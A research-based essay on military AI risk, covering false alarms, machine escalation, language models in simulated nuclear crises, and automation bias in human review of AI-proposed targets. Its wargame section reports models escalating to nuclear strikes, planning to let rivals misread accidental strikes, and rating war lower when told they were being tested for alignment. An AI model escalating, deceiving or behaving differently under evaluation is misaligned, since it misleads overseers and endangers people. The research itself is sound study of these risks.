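A crisis moves leaders from the first column towards the second. If the danger has risen to 1 in 100, they are right to be 91 per cent sure of an attack. But nobody can measure that danger, and leaders who have read alarming reports for a week may put it at 1 in 100 when it is still 1 in 100,000. They will then be 91 per cent sure of an attack when there is only a 1 per cent chance that it is real. Even if their estimate is correct, they would have about a one in eleven chance of starting the war by retaliating.

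Crises may also make the system less accurate. Aircraft fly closer to borders, both sides jam each other's sensors, and the signals look less like those in the tests. If the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the share of alarms that are real falls from 91 to about 50 per cent.

A second sensor with different weaknesses helps a great deal. Suppose leaders who are 91 per cent sure of an attack consult a radar that is as accurate as the first system but fails for unrelated reasons. If the radar shows nothing, the probability of an attack drops back to 1 in 100. If it also detects an attack, the probability rises to about 99.99 per cent. Consulting the radar takes time, but a second report from the first sensor is much less useful because the same fault may have produced both reports.

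On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations with Washington were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. David Hoffman tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he was not certain. He thought that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds. Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol explained in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2000 that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up.

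The five reported launches were no stronger evidence than one, because they all had the same cause. Petrov was right to consider how likely such an attack was in the first place and to look for a different kind of evidence. Popular accounts that sometimes credit him with saving the world single-handedly overstate his role, since he had no power to launch missiles and his superiors would also have had the radar data. Still, an officer who had learned to trust the system, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait had learned to trust theirs, might have passed the alarm on as real.

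Doubting every alarm would be dangerous too. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it, and about 20 minutes earlier the soldiers had heard an "all clear" and left their bunkers. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026), an Associated Press report on the Army's review, which the agency obtained, does not suggest that AI was involved. Engineers could make a warning system more sensitive to catch such drones, but with the same sensors it would also produce more false alarms.

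### Systems that react to each other

Two systems can produce a confrontation even if neither malfunctions. For example, a patrol drone might move closer whenever a radar starts to track it, while the other side's air-defence program raises its threat level whenever a drone comes closer. Each rule is sensible, but together they escalate the encounter. Neither side could find the problem by testing its own system alone, and neither has the other's software to test against.

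Nobody has documented a clash between states that began this way. The nearest military case was among allies. In the days between the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired a missile at the source. It was a Patriot radar, and nobody was hurt.

Financial markets provide a better-studied example. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to an automated program that was selling a very large number of futures contracts into a volatile market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.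 The exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, but no authority can do the same to two hostile armed forces. However, ships and armies move much more slowly than share prices, which gives people time to step in. The danger is therefore greatest where machines already act within seconds, as in air defence, drone combat and cyber operations. A hotline would usually be too slow to interrupt a clash this fast, though it could help to stop the next one. Human approval breaks the cycle of escalation only if the person has time to see that the other side may just be reacting.

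### What the known cases cannot show

The public hears about an error when it kills many people or somebody leaks it. Armed forces rarely disclose other errors, and outsiders don't know how many uses went well. Minab, one wrong target among more than 13,000, therefore doesn't establish the error rate. The White House described all the targets as legitimate, while The New York Times and others documented the destruction of civilian facilities. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day as Minab, which Central Command denies carrying out.

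Although investigators studied the older cases closely enough to make the causes fairly clear, those cases involved rule-based machines from decades ago. They show that people can trust a wrong classification and that tests can miss an ordinary situation, such as a friendly jet flying home. But they can't establish whether modern AI makes such mistakes more or less often.

To find the error rate for targeting, investigators would need a record of every target that AI helped to propose, including who rejected it, at which stage and why, or what was really there if forces attacked it. They could then check a random sample. If independent investigators checked 3,000 randomly chosen targets and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. As an easier first step, the Pentagon could run Palantir's new functions on the records of targets it has already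 struck and count how many they flag, though this would reveal only the errors that the software can recognise.

Near misses matter as well, and civil aviation collects reports of them systematically. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme for American pilots and controllers to report mistakes that hurt nobody. A similar scheme for military AI would have recorded the false report on the Chinese ship even if no official had spoken to CNN.

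The chance that an AI error will start a war is much harder to estimate because wars between major powers are so rare that even complete records would contain few or no examples. Researchers would instead have to count events that could have led to war, such as false alarms that officers dismissed and boardings that commanders halted, but governments publish neither.

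## Whether AI models escalate simulated crises

Researchers can simulate near-wars between major powers when they cannot observe them. In a typical experiment, a language model reads a description of a country and a crisis, then plays the country's leader or an adviser. It picks from a list of actions that may range from opening talks to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers score each action by severity and check whether the scores rise as the crisis continues. They repeat each run because a model can answer the same question differently every time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

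These experiments test whether a model resorts to force too readily when researchers supply the facts and the model makes the decisions. The ship incident involved a different failure, in which a chatbot got a fact wrong and officers decided what to do.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first and a few runs led to nuclear attacks, although *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4, the only one of the five not trained on human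 feedback, which companies use to make chatbots less harmful. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices changed with the scenario and could be more aggressive than the experts'.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the most publicised recent experiment, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose their actions at the same time. Each action had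 a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for a limited nuclear strike, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on cities.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. The one exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, which a random accident built into the game raised to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

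Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that the experiment led to alarming headlines. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to threats, while the study itself gives the same figure for both mutual nuclear signalling and the use of nuclear weapons. The study counts every choice at 450 or above as use, but the steps at 850 and 950 are only threats. On three occasions a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The counts also include accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 95 per cent, although the models' written reasoning makes clear that many of the strikes were deliberate.

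GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it reached 450 in 17 per cent and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six of eight. The deadline probably mattered, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even in a deadline scenario where the prize was mining rights. However, the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes, and two of them described a threat to the country's survival. The deadline also came with a rule that whoever held more territory on the last turn took everything, which made a final gamble attractive.

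When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes raised it by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew this was an accident. That side could have explained the accident in a public statement, but Payne quotes all three models planning to exploit the other side's misreading, for example by seeming more reckless than they were. A hotline does not help much if the side that had the accident prefers to let its rival believe it was deliberate.

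### What models recommend when asked once

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of staging whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios and cast real countries as the state that had to act. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

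Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model, a pattern that one average score per model would have hidden.

The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of all the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would have answered differently on another run.

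The models' advice also varied with the country they advised. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take that into account.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested which facts change a model's recommendation on whether to invade. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated 640 versions of five scenarios modelled on wars of this century, 100 times each, from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average was 35, and about a fifth of the ratings were above 50. High public support for the war raised the rating by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 and heavy civilian deaths by only 6.

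The low weight on civilian deaths partly results from the numbers in the prompts. The chance of victory was either at most 30 per cent or at least 70 per cent, a difference that could reverse a leader's decision. Civilian deaths were either at most 5,000 or at least 10,000, and a leader willing to accept 5,000 deaths might well accept 10,000. In the same test on other models, average ratings in one scenario ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the general willingness to invade depended heavily on the model.

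### Results that point the other way

Six months before the nuclear games, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) had found models very reluctant to escalate. Five models chose how to respond in a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a conflict over a trade route. They could negotiate for a certain half point, match the other side's move for a 50 per cent chance of one point, or escalate for a 25 per cent chance of two points. All three options are worth half a point on average, so a player who cared only about the average score would have no preference. The models escalated once in more than 700 valid decisions.

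The models did not always avoid confrontation, however. In the maritime crisis, they matched the other side in 75 per cent of decisions when the crisis was about avoiding a loss and in 45 per cent when it was about making a gain. In a French version of the border dispute, they escalated 12 times, or in about 5 per cent of decisions.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation in the kind of game that Rivera's team designed. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways to reduce risk before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

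This is good evidence that simple precautions can help, and a defence ministry could order its staff to use such a prompt without waiting for a treaty. But the scores still rose over the 14 days, and the experiment covered only one small model. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much more restrained, an officer who wants aggressive options can probably make it more aggressive just as easily. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps only if its usual answer is restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, yet it recommended nuclear use most often.

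### Why the results differ

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both King's College studies, so the age of the models cannot explain the contrast between them. It hardly ever escalated in the 2025 study, but reached 450 or higher in 86 per cent of its games in the later nuclear study. Most of that difference must come from the setup.

GPT-5.2 can be compared more widely because it was tested in the nuclear games, the benchmark and Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). In that study, nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game, with 30 runs for each condition. The opponent could not retaliate, a nuclear launch always won, and the prompt did not mention civilians.

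| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Last move of a board game that a launch always wins | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Payne, 2026, with a deadline | Full crisis game against another model | 450 or higher in every game |
| Payne, 2026, no deadline | Full crisis game against another model or itself | 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a real country, five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

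Part of the gap comes from comparing a rate per game with a rate per answer. The nuclear games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³²) would include at least one nuclear strike. A model that looks cautious in single answers can therefore look dangerous over a whole game. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, but the two rates are still not directly comparable.

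The rules of the nuclear games matter more. Territory went to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a large enough lead ended the game. Concessions lost ground, and no peaceful settlement could win. An all-out attack caused mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Escalating was therefore often good play, which may be why GPT-5.2 lost when it held back. The games show that models will use nuclear weapons when this helps them win, but not that they would recommend it when the costs are realistic. Still, many people would hesitate to destroy a city even in a game, and GPT-5.2 in Touchent's study almost always launched when it was already certain to win.

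The scenarios also encouraged the use of force. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the benchmark, similar sentences about a threat to national survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. This effect is far too small to explain the results in the table.

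Language can make a larger difference. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. But Touchent found no such effect in models that launched almost every time in English.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 20 recent models rated their willingness to start a war, with and without a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The sentence lowered the average rating from 21 to 7 out of 100, and the rating fell in all 20 models. This does not prove that the models were deceiving anyone, because the words "human values" also strongly hint at the answer the tester wants. Either way, if a defence ministry that has promised rigorous testing tells a model that it is being tested, the results may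 look much more peaceful than the advice that officers later receive.

The list of options can also distort answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of those answers proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy with force in reserve. Real advisers often propose such mixtures, which a fixed list forces into one category.

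Severity scores also involve judgement. On Rivera's scale, 30 peace initiatives cancel out one nuclear attack, and the scale for the nuclear games ranks a threat against cities above an actual limited strike. Both choices are defensible, but they affect the averages. Rivera's design used a language model to describe the consequences of each day's actions, so some of the escalation may come from that model.

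Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how unreliable an AI referee can be, using 378 actions from nine games about an AI security incident. Rerunning the referee changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust a score set by a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it could rule freely. Most recent crisis studies use fixed scores, so this problem mainly affects simulations in which an AI decides what happens next.

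### From advice to war

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already shape the discussions of human strategists. The danger therefore depends on how much the models' advice changes what people do, which none of the crisis experiments measured. Officers may well resist bad advice, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that military training can reduce automation bias.

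If a program regularly lists a nuclear threat among the options, officers may come to see such threats as a normal step, even if they reject the advice. Jensen and colleagues worry about this because models recommend threatening to use nuclear weapons far more often than using them. The concern is plausible, but nobody has shown that this happens.

Refusals make it harder to compare these experiments with real systems. The 2025 study of risk left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make the military decisions. Touchent presented the nuclear launch as a board game because several models would not answer when asked directly. The experiments leave out some of the most restrained behaviour of commercial chatbots, but military versions may not be as restrained, since Hegseth's January memo called for models without vendor restrictions on lawful military use. The models in the studies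 also lacked the classified documents, instructions and software that an armed force would add, any of which could change their answers.

People escalate too, so a fair test also has to include them. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models four simulations that students at American universities had already played, on topics including Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic. Both the students and the models generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Depending on the model, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The comparison is based on about a hundred student decisions, and the students were not experienced officials.

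Senior officials have not always been more restrained than AI models in war games. In his book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), Paul Bracken describes Proud Prophet, a secret American war game in 1983 that ended in a large nuclear exchange. But in a 2018 article in *International Security*, Reid Pauly examined the records of other Cold War games and found that elite players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that the models in the 2026 games crossed the nuclear threshold more readily than experienced people usually do, but the comparison is tentative because no officials have played under the same rules.

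### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would study people who receive AI advice. Researchers could recruit teams of serving officers and officials and give a randomly chosen half of the teams an AI adviser, set up as an armed force would use it. All the teams would face the same crises and write their own orders instead of choosing from a list. They could also wait, ask for more evidence or call the rival government. Umpires who did not know which teams had AI would score the orders by rules fixed in advance.

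Some of the crises should contain a false report, such as a wrong claim about a ship's cargo. The researchers would then know which uses of force were mistakes, and could see whether the adviser helped the team find the error or made them more confident in it. Other crises should contain a real attack, because an adviser that always recommended restraint would do well on false alarms but badly on real attacks.

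The main obstacle is the number of teams. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

teams, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of teams that use force without and with AI. If AI advice raised that share from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 teams in each group would be enough. If it raised the share from 20 to 30 per cent, each group would need about 290 teams. With four people to a team, that is more than 2,300 officers and officials.

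If teams with AI used force no more often than the other teams, even when the model recommended it, the alarming simulations would matter much less. If they used force more often, and mainly in response to false reports, governments would have a strong reason to keep AI advisers out of crisis rooms. Either result would apply only to the systems tested, so armed forces would have to repeat at least a smaller version of the experiment whenever they changed models. Under the Pentagon's current target, that could be within 30 days of each new release.

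## Whether human approval catches the errors

Governments that disagree about much else in military AI agree that a person should decide on the use of force. The Pentagon promises this for critical operational decisions, and an article in JUSTICE, a journal for Jewish lawyers, calls it a founding principle of the Israeli military that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. But people approved the strike on the school in Minab, and approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it notices when the software is wrong.

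Reviewers can also show the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject a program's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, often with part of it hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

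People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow the AI, at about 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those who knew least and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a little knowledge making people overconfident. These figures measure reliance on advice rather than automation bias, because some of the changes corrected a mistake.

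In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in about 8 per cent of cases and the public in about 18 per cent, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*

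The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

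The paper also finds that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably far too high. It covers 516 of the cadets' trials, about as many as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. For the same reason, the 8 per cent figure leaves out cadets who had made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its advice, although a reviewer who does that also lets the error through.

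*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school, found much heavier reliance on AI. In three experiments, 1,372 people each solved seven reasoning puzzles, and most could ask a chatbot for help. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give a confident wrong answer about half the time. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, and they were more confident in their answers overall.

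In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20 per cent in the control group, but still accepted more than half. Some people would have made the same mistakes alone, because the puzzles are trick questions and the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer.

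The timing of the advice probably explains part of the gap between the aircraft task and the puzzles. Everyone in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while the puzzle-solvers could start from the chatbot's answer. An armed force could likewise have reviewers assess a target before they see the software's recommendation, although this would take longer.

Soldiers deciding on strikes may be more suspicious of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky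 adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, and that more detailed information removed the difference.

The experiment Shereshevsky describes is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers rubber-stamp a program's recommendations. But according to that description, it measured how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether they could tell good targets from bad ones. A reviewer who distrusts every recommendation will stop some errors, but only by chance. Extra detail that makes people trust the software as much as a human officer is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify that trust.

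### People also make mistakes without AI

Officers make mistakes without AI too, so the fair comparison is between people with AI and people without it. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 Australian officer cadets to watch short films and decide whether to shoot a person who might be holding a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some films carried labels that imitated an AI's, and some of those labels were wrong.

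The labels made no significant difference. The cadets decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time when the picture was clear and 69.4 per cent when it was blurred, and they were usually confident even when they were wrong. Many told Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, and some cadets found the 20-second films too slow to feel urgent. Even so, rested people working without AI got about a quarter of these decisions wrong.

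In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the crew's error as algorithm aversion, but the inquiry put more weight on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

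The Wharton figures show how strong the argument for AI assistance is. If the chatbot is wrong in a share *q* of cases, the average accuracy of people who can use it is

71.0 − 39.5 × *q* per cent.

People using the chatbot get more answers right overall than the 45.8 per cent that people achieved alone, unless the chatbot is wrong more than about 64 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, they get about 70 per cent right. But when it is wrong, they get only 31.5 per cent right, which is worse than people who never consulted it. So AI can reduce the total number of errors even though its users are poor at catching the errors it makes.

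### A thousand targets in a day

If software proposed 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the number US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each without breaks would have 14.4 minutes per target. CIGI's *AI at War* repeats reports that Israeli personnel often took less than 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a program that identified some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the account of such short reviews is probably wrong, and points instead to the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

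A reviewer can compare a file with a recent satellite image in 14.4 minutes, if there is a recent image. If every target needed a two-hour check, the same list would require 167 reviewers. A large military could find that many, or check fixed targets months before a war, so an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft goes too far when it argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes. But someone has to decide to commit the people and the time.

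Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets, or 2 per cent, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, 4 wrong targets remain. How much a second reviewer helps depends on where the errors come from.

| How the review works | Wrong targets left out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer per target, with independent information | 4 |
| Two reviewers per target, each with independent information | 0.8 |
| One reviewer, when half the errors come from a database that reviewers also rely on | 12 |
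| Two reviewers, when half the errors come from that database | 10.4 |
| Any number of reviewers, when all the errors come from that database | 20 |

In the middle case, doubling the staff removes fewer than two wrong targets, while giving the original reviewers a source that exposes the database errors removes eight. The table's figure for two reviewers applies only if they work separately. If the second can see that the first has approved, the real figure will be worse.

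A catch rate of 80 per cent may also be optimistic. The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, but in this example only one target in 50 is wrong. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reviews of automation research similarly find more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate. If better software halved the number of wrong targets to 10, but reviewers relaxed and caught only 60 per cent of them, 4 would remain, the same number as before.

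Reviewers also reject correct targets. If they refuse 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, they make 49 mistaken refusals alongside the 16 justified ones. A commander would then find that about three-quarters of refusals were mistaken, and might well conclude that the reviewers were the problem.

Checking whether each target is lawful does not limit the total number of attacks either. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces often held back partly because they could not find or attack every lawful target, and that AI removes this limit. They suggest, among other things, a presumption that AI-assisted strikes above a fixed level of civilian harm are illegal.

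### What makes approval a real check

Reviewers need enough time to obtain new evidence, since rereading the same file will rarely expose a mistake in it. A scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's system, and a lawyer who has 30 seconds to advise. The officer has no standard procedure and has to invent a question for the ally's intelligence staff. In 90 seconds, the officer could probably get no more than an answer from the people who supplied the target.

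Independent information matters at least as much. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that legal writing about the duty to verify targets has concentrated on how long operators have to decide and on their knowledge and biases. The table suggests that even patient, well-trained reviewers fail if their only source is the one that misled the software.

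Officers can also use independent information to check a program's conclusion without knowing how the program reached it. For example, a new photograph may settle whether a building is a naval facility. This partly answers the objection in Responsible Statecraft that an officer who cannot see how a program reached its conclusion is only ratifying it. The objection is much stronger when the program infers from a man's contacts and movements that he is a militant, since there may be no other evidence to check the inference against.

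Enemies can make a second source worthless too. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, US officials worry that hostile AI agents will find ways to alter military data. Some errors never reach a reviewer. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that a commander with automation bias at least sees the alternatives and discounts them, whereas software that filters the options can remove some before the commander knows there was a choice. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error because participants only responded to advice.

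Training should include practice on cases with known errors and immediate feedback. At Wharton, this combination, along with payment, doubled the rejection of wrong answers. Wartime reviewers seldom get such feedback. They may never learn whether a target they approved matched its description in the file, especially if commanders skip the usual assessment after a strike, as Central Command did after Minab.

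Reviewers must be able to refuse without suffering for it. A refusal should stop the strike unless a more senior officer overrules it and records the reason. Without such a rule, reviewers have more incentive to approve, because a missile launcher they wrongly spare may kill people on their own side the next day, while a mistaken approval may never be discovered. Demand for targets also grows as a war goes on. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior US military official describes what happens once the initial list runs out: "Now you're demanding targets." War on the Rocks argues that commanders' attitudes determine whether officers see judgement as a duty or as friction to minimise.

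### What the competing formulas allow

States and campaigners describe the human role in several ways. A "human in the loop" approves each attack, while a "human on the loop" watches the system attack on its own and can stop it. The Pentagon directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and campaigners use "meaningful human control". The table applies each phrase to three cases.

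| Formula | An officer approves each target after 20 seconds | An officer watches an automatic gun and can stop it | An officer sends a drone to hunt radars and cannot recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Human on the loop | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed if the military considers it appropriate | Allowed if the military considers it appropriate | Allowed if the military considers it appropriate |
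| Meaningful human control | Not allowed if the officer cannot really judge the target | Allowed if the officer has time to react | Not allowed, on most campaigners' reading |

"Human in the loop" requires a person to approve each attack but sets no standard for the quality of the decision, so a 20-second approval satisfies it. American officials often use the phrase, although the directive does not require such approval. The United States told the CCW in 2018 that the directive's term "appropriate" is "a flexible term", because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is sensible for a ship's missile defences, which have only seconds to react. But the military that wants the weapon decides what level of judgement is appropriate, just as it decides which safeguards are "appropriate" under the Political Declaration.

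Human supervision is weak when machines act faster than people can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision times turn a "human on the loop" into a rubber stamp. A sailor watching an automatic gun can probably stop it only after it has fired at the first aircraft.

"Meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 began to promote in 2013, is the only one of the four formulas that concerns the quality of the decision, but it is vague. Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to make it more precise in 2015 by proposing that operators should make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use tested weapons they have trained on. These conditions cover most of what a reviewer needs, but not the power to refuse without penalty. A government could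 also accept the phrase and dispute what "enough information" means.

AI companies have set their own limits, mainly ruling out fully autonomous weapons. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, call this a "remarkably low bar" because it concentrates on extreme cases. Their criticism also applies to requiring a "human in the loop". Minab and the planned boarding of the Chinese ship both met that requirement, since people made every decision.

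### Commanders' warnings in 2026

Some of the clearest warnings have come from officers who want more AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit, but said humans must first be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended. An analyst in his command had produced the false report on the Chinese ship that spring, though nothing suggests that Bradley was referring to it.

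Asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official said the aim was to help troops find and strike targets more quickly. Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reports both Bradley's caution and Hegseth's statement to Congress in April that the military was "AI-first with everything we do". The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told Defense One that officers must remain able to critique what AI shows them and make sure it does not fool them.

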